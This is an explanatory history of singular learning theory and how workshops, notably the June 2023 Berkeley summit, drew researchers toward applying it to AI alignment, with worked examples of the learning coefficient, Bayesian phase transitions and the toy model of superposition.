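# How workshops brought mathematicians into singular learning theory for AI alignment, 2023 to 2026

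## The mathematics: singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to describe how models such as neural networks learn from data. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators from around 2000. He set it out in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). For a long time, few others read this work. Daniel Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician who later took up SLT, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that as far as he knew, only Watanabe's circle had really studied how singular models learn in the Bayesian sense.

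In June 2023 a two-week summit in Berkeley connected the theory with research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to act as their developers and users intend. In the event's announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) described the hope that the theory might help people understand what happens inside a system while it learns, and so help them align the trained system.

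Alignment is hard partly because engineers don't write a neural network's behaviour directly. They choose the data and training procedure that produce it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and can then behave differently on new inputs. Tests on familiar data will not tell them apart. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network through its internal features and circuits (groups of connected parts that together do one job). SLT instead starts with the space of all the settings a network could have and studies which of them the data favour.

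### Regular and singular models

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of a list of d numbers, the parameters. In a neural network these are the weights. The data come from some true distribution q(x), which nobody knows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K(w) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It differs only by a constant from the expected loss L(w), which is the average of −log p(x|w) over the true data distribution. Common training losses such as squared error and cross-entropy have this form, so K and the expected loss have the same shape.

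Bayesian statisticians start with a prior distribution φ(w) over parameters and reweight it by how well each w explains the data, rather than picking one best w. After n data points, the resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those n points. In SLT, "learning" means the change in this posterior as n grows, which involves no training algorithm.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to tiny changes in the parameters, must be positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Linear regression models are usually regular. In a regular model, the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows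 around a single best parameter as data accumulate, and many of the standard theorems of statistics depend on this.

Neural networks are singular models, and one hidden unit is enough to show it. An example is the function f(x) = b · ReLU(ax), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a and halving b gives the same output for every x. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

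If this rescaling were the only degeneracy, it would be just a nuisance, since one could divide it out, as Murfet concedes in the AXRP interview. The interesting degeneracy varies from one point in parameter space to another. Suppose the unit above should output zero. It does so whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the correct parameters form two crossing lines. At the crossing point, one can move along either line without changing the function, but changing both numbers at once changes it. Geometers call this point a singularity, and a smooth curve has none. In a large network, different ways of solving a task leave different amounts of freedom to change the parameters without changing the function, and SLT is mostly about comparing them.

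### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The comparison needs a number, and Watanabe's number comes from volume. Fix a small tolerance ε and ask how much of parameter space has K(w) < ε. Call that volume V(ε) and let ε fall towards zero. Under the conditions of the theory,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that a great many parameters are nearly perfect. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity in a neighbourhood of one particular parameter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, who also devised a way to estimate it in real networks, explain it in bits: when m = 1, it is the number of extra bits needed to pin the parameter down when the tolerated error halves.

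Two examples in two dimensions show how λ and m can vary. First let K = w₁² + w₂². The region K < ε is a disc of radius √ε with area πε. The exponent of ε is 1 and there is no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case. In d dimensions the disc becomes a ball with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

Now let K = w₁²w₂², on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. Up to a constant factor, this is what one gets from the model y = w₁w₂x + noise when the truth is noise alone. K vanishes along both axes, and the region K < ε is the set where |w₁w₂| < √ε, a cross with long tapering arms. Integrating over the four quadrants gives its area:

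V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε)

As ε approaches 0, the second term dominates. It contains ε to the power 1/2 and the logarithm to the power 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22, some 700 times the disc's area of about 0.0003. Reducing the tolerance to a hundredth of that value shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the cross's area by a factor of only about seven.

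Murfet illustrates the theory with a family of models between these extremes. Suppose a model has ten parameters, but near a minimum its loss looks like a sum of only eight squares. The other two directions don't affect the loss, so λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 10/2 = 5. In such cases λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss, which is why Murfet, Wei and colleagues treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. They acknowledge that this count is strange in general, because 2λ need not be a whole number. It also depends on the true distribution the model is trained to learn. In small networks, they found that a simpler true distribution gives a lower λ, whereas in a regular model λ is d/2 for any true distribution.

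### What resolution of singularities contributes

Both areas above yield to a first-year integral. For the K of a real model, a function of many variables whose zero set crosses and folds back on itself, no such integral is in sight. Here algebraic geometry comes in. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that one can always resolve singularities: there is a change of variables w = g(u) that untangles the zero set, so that near every point it looks like coordinate axes or planes crossing squarely. In the new variables K is a single product of powers,

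K = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

and the factor by which the substitution stretches or squeezes volume is, up to a harmless positive function, also a product of powers, with exponents h₁ to h_d. After that λ is a matter of arithmetic. It is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all the coordinates and all the patches of the new space, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for that value in one patch.

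The cross needs no substitution. Both its k's are 1 and both its h's are 0, so each coordinate gives 1/2. Therefore λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because the two coordinates tie. For the disc, substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, which geometers call a blow-up, turns w₁² + w₂² into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The substitution scales areas by |u₁|, so k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the result from the disc's area.

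Geometers already had an object like λ, which they call the real log canonical threshold. It is the real-number counterpart of a well-established invariant in complex algebraic geometry. "Invariant" here means that every valid resolution gives the same λ. The formula also explains why λ is always a rational number.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, and repeated blow-ups will find one in principle, but finding a usable one for a given model takes skill. It helps that λ depends only on the ideal (roughly, the system of polynomial equations) that defines the set of true parameters, so a geometer can replace the equations with easier ones before starting. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) developed tools of this kind and remarked that no program for computing these thresholds existed. Watanabe (2024), in *Review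 and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists the models for which people have since worked out λ, including deep linear networks, mixtures of normal distributions, matrix factorisation and hidden Markov models. The list is respectable but short for two decades of work, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still describes the literature on the real threshold as sparse compared with that on the complex one. A mathematician trained in singularities who came to SLT in 2023 would have found unsolved problems stated in familiar terms.

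### The free energy

The learning coefficient earns its name through the free energy, the quantity statisticians use to compare models:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model as a whole, averaged over its prior, assigned to the data. Lower free energy means stronger evidence. Watanabe's central theorem describes how it grows with the number of data points:

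Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here w₀ is an optimal parameter, logarithms are natural, and O(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. The first term measures fit, and the second penalizes complexity at a rate set by λ.

A rough argument shows where λ comes from. With n data points, the factor exp(−nK(w)) makes the contribution of any parameter whose K is much larger than 1/n negligible. This leaves the region K < 1/n, whose volume is about n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) by the law above. The negative logarithm of this volume gives the two middle terms of the theorem. The hard part, which needs Hironaka's result, is proving that the volume law holds and that random fluctuations in the data do not invalidate the argument.

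Most statisticians know a special case of Watanabe's formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter. BIC sets λ = d/2 and m = 1, the values for a regular model, so its complexity penalty is too large for a singular one. The disc and the cross each have two parameters, so at n = 1,000 BIC gives both a penalty of 6.9. Watanabe's formula gives the same penalty for the disc but only about 1.5 for the cross.

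BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve and is mathematically invalid for singular models. Murfet, Wei and colleagues observe that BIC would almost never select a deep network, because d is in the millions or more and the penalty would outweigh any gain in fit. With λ in place of d/2, a huge network can have strong evidence in its favour. If the model can represent the truth exactly, λ also determines the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data, which is close to λ/n. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, concludes that the "simpler" solutions of the familiar slogan are those with smaller λ, however many parameters they have.

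### A Bayesian phase transition, with numbers

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of one model's parameter space, each with its own lowest loss and λ, and here the theory differs most from the bell-curve approximation. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its local free energy.

Take two regions. Region A contains a simple solution and region B an accurate one. The loss in A is higher by 0.01 per data point, and its λ is lower by 5. If the smaller terms cancel, the free energy of A minus that of B is

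0.01n − 5 log n

While this difference is negative, A holds most of the probability. The first term grows steadily with n and the second grows more and more slowly, so B eventually holds most of the probability instead. The two terms are equal when n / log n = 5/0.01 = 500, at n ≈ 4,170.

| Data points n | Cost to A of its worse fit (0.01n) | Saving to A from its lower λ (5 log n) | Share of posterior in A |
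|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | above 99.99% |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 81% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about half |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | practically none |

Increasing the data from 4,000 points to 4,500 moves nearly all of the probability from one region of parameter space to the other. This shift is called a Bayesian phase transition, and the two regions may lie far apart and solve the problem in unrelated ways. In a regular model, more data only concentrates the posterior further around the parameters it already favors.

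Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this calculation to make an argument about alignment. Let B be the behaviour that the developers wanted, specified perfectly by the training data, and let A be a shortcut that gets most cases right. Even though nothing in the data is wrong, the posterior settles on A until there is enough data, then jumps to B. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is hard to read it as more, since no one knows λ for the honest and shortcut solutions in any system of practical interest. In a 2024 review, Watanabe raises the more practical worry that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone off course. He adds that inspecting the parameters of a singular model will not settle whether the machine has learned what its designer intended, because those parameters have no unique meaning.

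### Where the theorem stops

The expansion applies for large n, but a phase transition happens at a particular n, where the remainder may still matter. The remainder does not grow with n, but it need not be small. If the constants in the example differed by 5 in favour of region A, the crossover would move from about 4,170 data points to about 4,730. If the gaps in loss and λ were smaller, the constants alone could determine which region is favoured. Murfet acknowledges in the AXRP interview that the theory alone could not rule this out, and that it was reasonable to doubt whether such transitions occur even in toy systems until someone checked.

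Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free energy formula on a network trained to compress six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. Its good solutions arrange the weights as regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss but λ = 8.5, because it constrains three more parameters. The formula predicted that the posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600. The researchers sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each value of n, and saw the move between 600 and 700. That is a good result for an asymptotic formula, though the network was very small and the researchers put little trust in the comparison below n = 400.

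The theorem also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning it agrees with its Taylor series near each point. ReLU has a corner at zero, and Chen and colleagues found that their loss is not analytic at the square configurations. Another condition limits how much the log-likelihood ratio may vary relative to its average. This condition holds automatically when the model can represent the truth exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

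The largest gap, though, is between Bayesian learning and the way engineers train networks. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, each time using a small random batch of data. It produces one setting of the weights, not a posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect such a method to favour singular solutions. Transitions in the posterior also need not match transitions during training. Chen and colleagues note that a posterior can jump between regions that are far apart or separated by a high ridge of loss, which a network moving in small steps may never cross. They never saw the move from pentagon to hexagon in a training run.

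The gap may be narrower than it looks. *Math for AI safety* cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. The 2026 paper on Langevin dynamics also studies gradient descent with random noise added at each step. It finds a pull towards the more singular parts of the set of minima, which grows without limit close to them. That result again needs an analytic loss, and ordinary SGD has a different kind of noise. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD training. In 2023, alignment researchers bet, without a proof, that Bayesian transitions underlie sudden changes during training.

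## First contacts and the Berkeley summit of June 2023

When Daniel Murfet started reading Watanabe in Melbourne, the small group working on SLT was mostly in Japan. In his 2024 AXRP interview, Murfet named one person outside that group, Shaowei Lin, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory in the United States with the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels.

The field was still small in June 2023, when Liam Carroll, one of Murfet's master's students, drew up a reading list. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he knew of two research groups, Watanabe's at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Murfet's in Melbourne. He listed five theses, one by Lin from 2011 and four master's theses finished between October 2021 and October 2022. At least two of the master's theses, Carroll's own and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's, were by Murfet's students.

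The Melbourne group also ran a weekly online seminar. Judging by the session titles on the video page *Singular Learning Theory - Seminar 22*, it began with "What is learning?" and the Fisher information, and reached Watanabe's main theorem by the twelfth meeting. Around the end of 2022 it turned to scaling laws (the regular improvement of networks with size and data) and in-context learning (language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt). The recording of session 22, on open problems, had 50 plays about a year after it was posted.

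The theory was also hard to use. Murfet recalled that much of the work consisted of one PhD student computing λ for one model, which took serious algebraic geometry each time. He was very pessimistic about ever estimating λ for networks with a hundred million parameters, because that seemed to require accurate samples from the posterior, which he thought nobody could get. His colleague Susan Wei and his PhD student Edmund Lau tried an approximate sampler that needed little compute anyway. It worked better than he expected, though for some time nobody knew how far to trust it in larger models. Many statisticians were already using one product of SLT, Watanabe's WBIC, in place of BIC. WBIC estimates a model's free energy without first working out λ.

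### Murfet's change of mind

Murfet came to SLT through an interest in deep learning, not through alignment. He trained as an algebraic geometer and spent years on derived categories, the mathematics of string theory and then linear logic, a logic that treats assumptions as resources a proof uses up. He had followed deep learning as a spectator since about 2012. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, and an early paper on scaling laws by Hestness and colleagues made him suspect that deep learning had real scientific content, and he looked for a way to study it with the tools he had. He opened Watanabe's 2009 book, decided that geometry couldn't possibly be that useful for statistics, and put it away, but he came back to it later.

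Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, emailed Murfet to ask how SLT might apply to AI alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email. He told Daniel Filan in an interview that he hadn't thought the writer was a lunatic, but that he doesn't get to all his mail. Gietelink Oldenziel kept trying, and Murfet eventually replied that he didn't think SLT was useful for alignment.

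That answer was reasonable at the time. The alignment research that made immediate sense to Murfet as a mathematician was by people like Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who prove theorems about idealised reasoners and learners. He could follow it, but it seemed far from the statistics he knew. (Others found such work hard to follow. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a $100,000 grant to Kosoy in 2023, wrote that he hadn't found anyone else who could explain her work to him in a straightforward way.) SLT also had an unsolved problem, the gap between Bayesian posteriors and SGD.

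Consistency was part of what moved Murfet. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the control of intelligent machines decades before the modern alignment literature. Murfet thought the problem serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. Later he came to believe that AI was going to work, but for a while he didn't connect this with his belief that the problem was serious. Gietelink Oldenziel's questions forced him to. As he read more of the alignment literature and understood it better, he became less satisfied with his first answer.

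The other part was about the value of his own job. Murfet sees mathematics as a collective human effort to understand the world, to which he makes small contributions. If he doesn't prove a certain result, it may be decades before someone else does, and he had thought that bringing such results forward was a good use of a working life. But if machines will soon do the same work in twenty seconds for a few cents of electricity, his contributions are worth much less. Mathematics moves so slowly that it hardly matters whether "soon" means ten years or thirty. The more he believed this would happen, the harder he found it to go on with his old research.

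This second argument doesn't involve singularities. It would give any mathematician who accepts the forecast, including a number theorist, a reason to look for other work. So Murfet's change of mind is decent evidence about what can move a mathematician towards alignment, but rather weak evidence that SLT helps with alignment. SLT determined where he went next because he had a comparative advantage in it.

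Murfet also had a shorter way to go than most, because he had already moved from pure geometry to studying learning machines and had taught himself the statistics. His former student Farrugia-Roberts cared more about alignment than anyone else around him, and Murfet credits their conversations as among those that persuaded him.

By 2024 Murfet could also say what an SLT researcher might contribute. He took the problem from Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who argued in 2022 that the capabilities of AI systems may generalize further than their alignment. In Murfet's version, developers shape a network's behaviour mostly by choosing its training data. Some patterns in that data, such as arithmetic, explain a very wide range of cases, and the network may learn them more deeply than the patterns developers included to make it behave well. If the data change, as they do when a system is deployed,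 the shallower patterns may be the first to break. Researchers might eventually use SLT tools to measure how deep or fragile a network's structures are. Filan objected that it wasn't obvious what this would look like in practice. Murfet sketched some steps, and admitted that the story didn't yet have much support.

Murfet, the first mathematician to move from SLT to alignment, did so because of a persistent correspondent, a former student and a lot of reading, not because of a workshop. In early 2025 he left the university to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

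### Introductions for newcomers

Anyone else had to learn the theory from two dense textbooks. Jesse Hoogland was among the first to write something easier for alignment readers. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology startup before turning to AI safety (*Announcing Timaeus*, 2023). He then went through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The *Singular Learning Theory* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment community discusses its work, lists his post "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" among its introductory references. Another of his posts discussed how singularities affect the way a network moves during training.

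Carroll's posts went further into the mathematics. He adapted them from his 2021 thesis on phase transitions in neural networks to accompany the summit's lectures. The main four appeared between 16 and 24 June 2023, the last on the day the in-person part was due to begin. He assumed readers knew basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but not algebraic geometry, which he only touched on. The series builds up to two-layer ReLU networks small enough for him to classify all their degeneracies. He changed the true distribution step by step in these networks and showed the posterior moving from one kind of solution to another, sometimes abruptly and sometimes smoothly. He warned at the start that Watanabe had proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were still speculative.

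Two comments under the first post raised questions a sceptical newcomer would ask. One reader asked what SLT adds and whether the geometry was needed at all. The reader argued that a computer stores a network's weights as a finite string of bits, so one can count how many strings produce each function. On this view, functions produced by many strings are "simple", and a training method that wanders randomly among good solutions will find them more often.

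In the counting argument, a rare function has a fixed handicap that a modest amount of extra data can overcome. In SLT the handicap grows as λ log n, so the switch from a simple solution to an accurate one happens at different values of n in the two accounts. The commenter has a point for very large n, since the region of good parameters can't keep shrinking once it reaches the precision of the stored numbers.

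The other reader thought Carroll had been unfair to classical learning theory by describing it as counting parameters. The reader correctly pointed out that Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory, a central part of the classical account, depends on how many different behaviours a class of models can produce, not on how many parameters it has. SLT is therefore not the only theory that goes beyond counting parameters. But the reader accepted that the classical predictions still fail to explain why neural networks generalize.

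### What the organisers planned

The organisers wanted to teach SLT to alignment researchers, start new collaborations and develop tools based on the theory. The first week, called the Primer, consisted of online introductory lectures, and the second of research talks and joint work in Berkeley. They also set aside a weekend for a hackathon on new SLT tools. Two days before the start, Lin wrote that real progress on alignment would probably need breakthroughs in understanding what an AI system knows and how it came to know it, though this understanding would not solve alignment on its own.

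Accounts of the summit's dates and venue differ. The organisers gave the dates as 19 June to 2 July, with the online part ending on 23 June and the in-person part starting on 24 June at the Rose Garden Inn. Lin gave 1 July as the last day. The summary in his announcement named the Rose Garden Inn as the venue for the second week, but further down he named a house called Atlantis on Piedmont Avenue. Both venues are in Berkeley, and the organisers mentioned accommodation for the second week, so participants may have slept in one and met in the other, though this is a guess. The start date, the online first week and the Berkeley second week are well established. The summit ended on either Saturday 1 July or Sunday 2 July.

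The first week's lectures went out live from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. Neither Lin nor the organisers listed an organising committee. In a conversation with Filan a year later, Murfet credited Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several students with developing his ideas, and just afterwards Filan spoke of "you guys" running the event. Van Wingerden had the same physics degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

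Registration was free, and the announcements don't name a funder, but some related funding is documented. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, gave Carroll $8,000 in February 2023 for six weeks of writing about SLT for computer scientists. People still consult the resulting lecture notes. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the grant in the fund's report *April 2023*, along with $316,000 for MATS and $23,544 for twelve more episodes of Filan's podcast. The fund also approved $72,827 for a similar event, a two-day workshop in Japan to introduce about 20 AI researchers there to about 20 alignment researchers.

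### The Primer lectures

The organisers advertised the Primer's topics as thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT, in that order. They added sessions on experiments, AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability, and aimed the week at people with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. The lectures came in numbered series, so the recordings preserve the order within each series but not across the week. Carroll put the total at more than 20 hours.

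It makes sense to begin a course on statistics with thermodynamics because the two subjects share a formula. The posterior weights each parameter by exp(−nL), and physicists use the same expression, with the inverse temperature in place of n, for the probability that a system is in a state of energy L. Collecting more data is then like cooling the system. The free energy is the same quantity that physicists use to predict whether water will be liquid or frozen at a given temperature, and a posterior's jump from one region to another resembles freezing.

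Catastrophe theory studies how the minima of a function appear, merge and vanish as a parameter changes. For example, the function x⁴ + ax² has one minimum when a is positive, at zero and with an ordinary quadratic shape, and two when a is negative, one on each side of zero. At a = 0, where one minimum becomes two, the function is x⁴ and its minimum is unusually flat. The region where x⁴ is below ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 at this minimum, compared with 1/2 at an ordinary quadratic one. Lectures about physical systems belong in a course on singular models because the degenerate case sits at the boundary between two qualitatively different situations. One of these lectures, "Singularities and nonlinear dynamics", was the third in the physics series and ran for 80 minutes, according to the video page *Singular Learning Theory - Part 1*.

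The SLT lectures got well into the proofs. Leon Lang, who was working through the material at the time, wrote a note on a single slide from the talk labelled "SLT low 4", about how zeta functions enter the derivation of the free energy. The idea is easier than the name suggests. Define

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

This is finite when z is positive. When z is negative, the integrand grows without limit near the true parameters, where K is zero, and if z is negative enough, the integral diverges. The value of z at which this first happens depends on how much volume is near the true parameters. If the volume with K below ε scales as ε^λ, the integral behaves near zero like the integral of ε^(z+λ−1), which first diverges at z = −λ. So the first point where ζ diverges gives the learning coefficient λ, and how strongly it diverges there gives the multiplicity m.

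For the cross-shaped example, K = w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, one can do the whole calculation in a line. With a constant prior, which doesn't affect the answer, the integral splits into two equal factors of 2/(2z + 1), so

ζ(z) = 4 / (2z + 1)²

ζ has a pole at z = −1/2, and the square in the denominator gives it multiplicity 2. The area of the cross gave the same values. For a real network, the integral splits like this only after a geometer has resolved the singularities. One then works back from ζ to the volume law, and from there to the free energy.

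Watanabe gave a keynote, which lasts just under half an hour on the recording. Lin had promised that the Primer would outline a research agenda for applying SLT to alignment. Judging by its title, the 22-minute talk "The Plan" probably contained this outline. The agenda, developmental interpretability, appeared in writing the following month.

Murfet later said that the proposal to use SLT to study how networks develop was quite speculative in mid-2023. He said it was fair to think there was "some road to walk" before anyone could rule out that the theory was a nerd-snipe, a problem that absorbs a certain kind of clever person whether or not it is useful.

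### The toy model of superposition

For the second week, the organisers chose the toy model of superposition as the single example on which to try out the first week's mathematics. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who had published the model in 2022, wanted to understand how a network might represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This matters for interpretability because if one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal what the network is doing.

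The model takes a list x of n numbers called features, squeezes it into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Each column is an arrow in m-dimensional space, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. When a feature is active, the network's internal state moves along that feature's arrow. To read the feature back, the network computes how far the state has moved in that direction, adds the bias and applies ReLU.

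Four features can fit in two dimensions if their arrows point north, east, south and west, each with length 1, and the biases are zero. If only the north feature is active, at 0.7, the network moves 0.7 to the north, and the north reading is 0.7. The east and west readings are zero because those directions are at right angles to the movement. The south reading is −0.7, which ReLU turns into zero, so all four outputs are correct.

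But if north is at 0.7 and south at 0.5, the two movements mostly cancel. The network ends up 0.2 to the north, so it outputs 0.2 for north and 0 for south. North and east can be active together without interfering. This arrangement therefore works well as long as opposite features are rarely active at once. The extra storage relies on features being sparse, meaning that most of them are inactive most of the time.

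Five features can be arranged as arrows in a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, but an active feature then also produces a reading of about 0.31 times its own value at each neighbour. The network can suppress these false readings with negative biases, and lengthen the arrows to compensate for the biases' effect on the true reading. With six features, the network can either arrange all six arrows in a hexagon, where they interfere more, or keep a pentagon and leave the sixth feature unrepresented.

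Chen and colleagues tested this choice later in 2023, and the learning coefficients of the two shapes follow from counting parameters. Six arrows in two dimensions have 12 coordinates, and the six biases bring the total to 18 parameters. Turning all the arrows by the same angle changes no output, which leaves 17 directions that can affect the loss. In the hexagon all 17 do, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon the sixth arrow has length zero and all the biases are negative, so ReLU still gives zero after a small change to that arrow's two coordinates or its bias. Those three directions therefore don't affect the loss, and λ = 14/2 = 7.

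The example suited a mixed audience. Alignment researchers already knew the model and cared about it. Carroll noted that it was one of several cases in which interpretability researchers had connected sudden changes in a network with the formation of its circuits. For geometers, it was a real neural network in which they could calculate λ at a good solution by hand. But with only 18 parameters and perfectly symmetrical solutions, it is about as easy a case for the theory as a nonlinear network can be, so success there is little evidence that the theory would work on a language model.

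It's hard to say how far the participants got with it in Berkeley, since there seems to be no public account of the week's working sessions or of what the hackathon teams built. The published study of the toy model is consistent with the plan for the second week, but that doesn't show that the week led to the study. In his interview, Murfet spoke of the study as his own group's work and didn't trace it to the summit.

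### Who came, and who was new

The organisers advertised five speakers by name, "and others". With Watanabe and Filan, that gives seven people whose connection with the event is clear.

| Person | Background | Contact with SLT before the summit | Part in the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumio Watanabe | Researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology | Founded the theory | Keynote |
| Shaowei Lin | Doctorate with Sturmfels | Thesis on SLT, 2011 | Advertised speaker |
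| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometer in Melbourne | Led a research group on it | Advertised speaker |
| Susan Wei | Murfet's colleague in Melbourne | Published on it with Murfet | Advertised speaker |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Doctoral student in London | Asked Murfet about its use for alignment | Advertised speaker |
| Jesse Hoogland | Physicist who had moved into AI safety | Wrote introductory posts | Advertised speaker |
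| Daniel Filan | Host of an AI safety podcast | Had heard others mention it | Attended lectures |

The mathematical expertise on this list came from people who already worked on SLT, and the others came from alignment. The list includes no mathematician who first encountered SLT in Berkeley, though there may well have been some in the audience, and the organisers' "others" could include one or two. But the stated purpose was to familiarize alignment researchers with the theory, and although the Primer covered the alignment material a geometer would need, it also spent time on algebraic geometry, which a geometer would already know. The first event mostly recruited alignment researchers to SLT rather than mathematicians to alignment.

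No attendance figures seem to have been published for either the online week or the in-person week. The organisers said that remote places would be available to everyone, but warned that beds for the second week might already have run out. Figures for the two weeks would not be directly comparable, because someone who watched two lectures online had much less chance of finding a collaborator than someone who spent a week in Berkeley working on the toy model.

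Filan's account is the fullest from someone who came to learn. He first heard of SLT from Hoogland at an effective altruism conference. Hoogland said he was interested in a "weird math theory", and Filan told him to follow his dreams. Other people later mentioned it too, including Quintin Pope, a guest on Filan's podcast. When Filan heard that there would be a week of lectures, he thought it sounded interesting enough to take the week off. He can be heard on the recordings as, in his words, "some guy" asking "kind of basic questions".

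Filan recalls that at some point in 2023 the whole alignment community seemed to be talking about SLT as the key to everything. He was exaggerating for effect, but by his account interest had spread by word of mouth before the lectures began. The lectures then gave interested people something definite to do. They also prepared Filan well for a long, well-informed interview with Murfet the next year, though he doesn't say that they changed what he worked on.

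Recordings of the lectures were available online after the event, with some interruptions. A reader who wanted to study them commented on Carroll's post that the YouTube channel had disappeared. Carroll replied that the playlist had "splintered a bit" and posted a new link.

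## The developmental interpretability agenda of July 2023

On 12 July 2023, less than two weeks after the summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden (2023) marked the end of the event with a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to follow a network through training and explain it one sudden change at a time, using SLT to define these changes, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually starts from a finished network.

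The central idea probably came from Murfet rather than from the summit. In a grant application on Manifund, a funding website, the same team traced it to his "SLT for Alignment Plan", which grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community he had founded. In an interview with Filan for AXRP's *38.2* (2024), Hoogland also credited Murfet with proposing the agenda. The team wrote in the application that roughly 140 people attended the summit online and 40 in person. These are the organisers' own round numbers and don't include a count of mathematicians.

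### From sudden changes to a finished network

During training, a network's loss often stays flat for a while and then drops quickly. Researchers sometimes find that a new structure has formed inside the network during the drop. The agenda's two main examples were the toy model of superposition and the induction head, a component of language models that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If "Professor Oduya" occurs early in a text, an induction head makes "Oduya" a likelier guess after the next "Professor". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, together with the model's ability to learn from its prompt.

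Hoogland and colleagues added further cases, including the chess concepts that the game-playing program AlphaZero learns during training. They also cited a conjecture by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that "phase changes are everywhere". Their own working hypothesis was weaker. They thought that enough of what a network knows, though not all of it, arrives in sudden transitions for these to be a sensible way to organise the study of networks. They made testing this an immediate priority. In the grant application, the team made a stronger claim, that there were empirical and theoretical reasons to believe that transitions dominate training.

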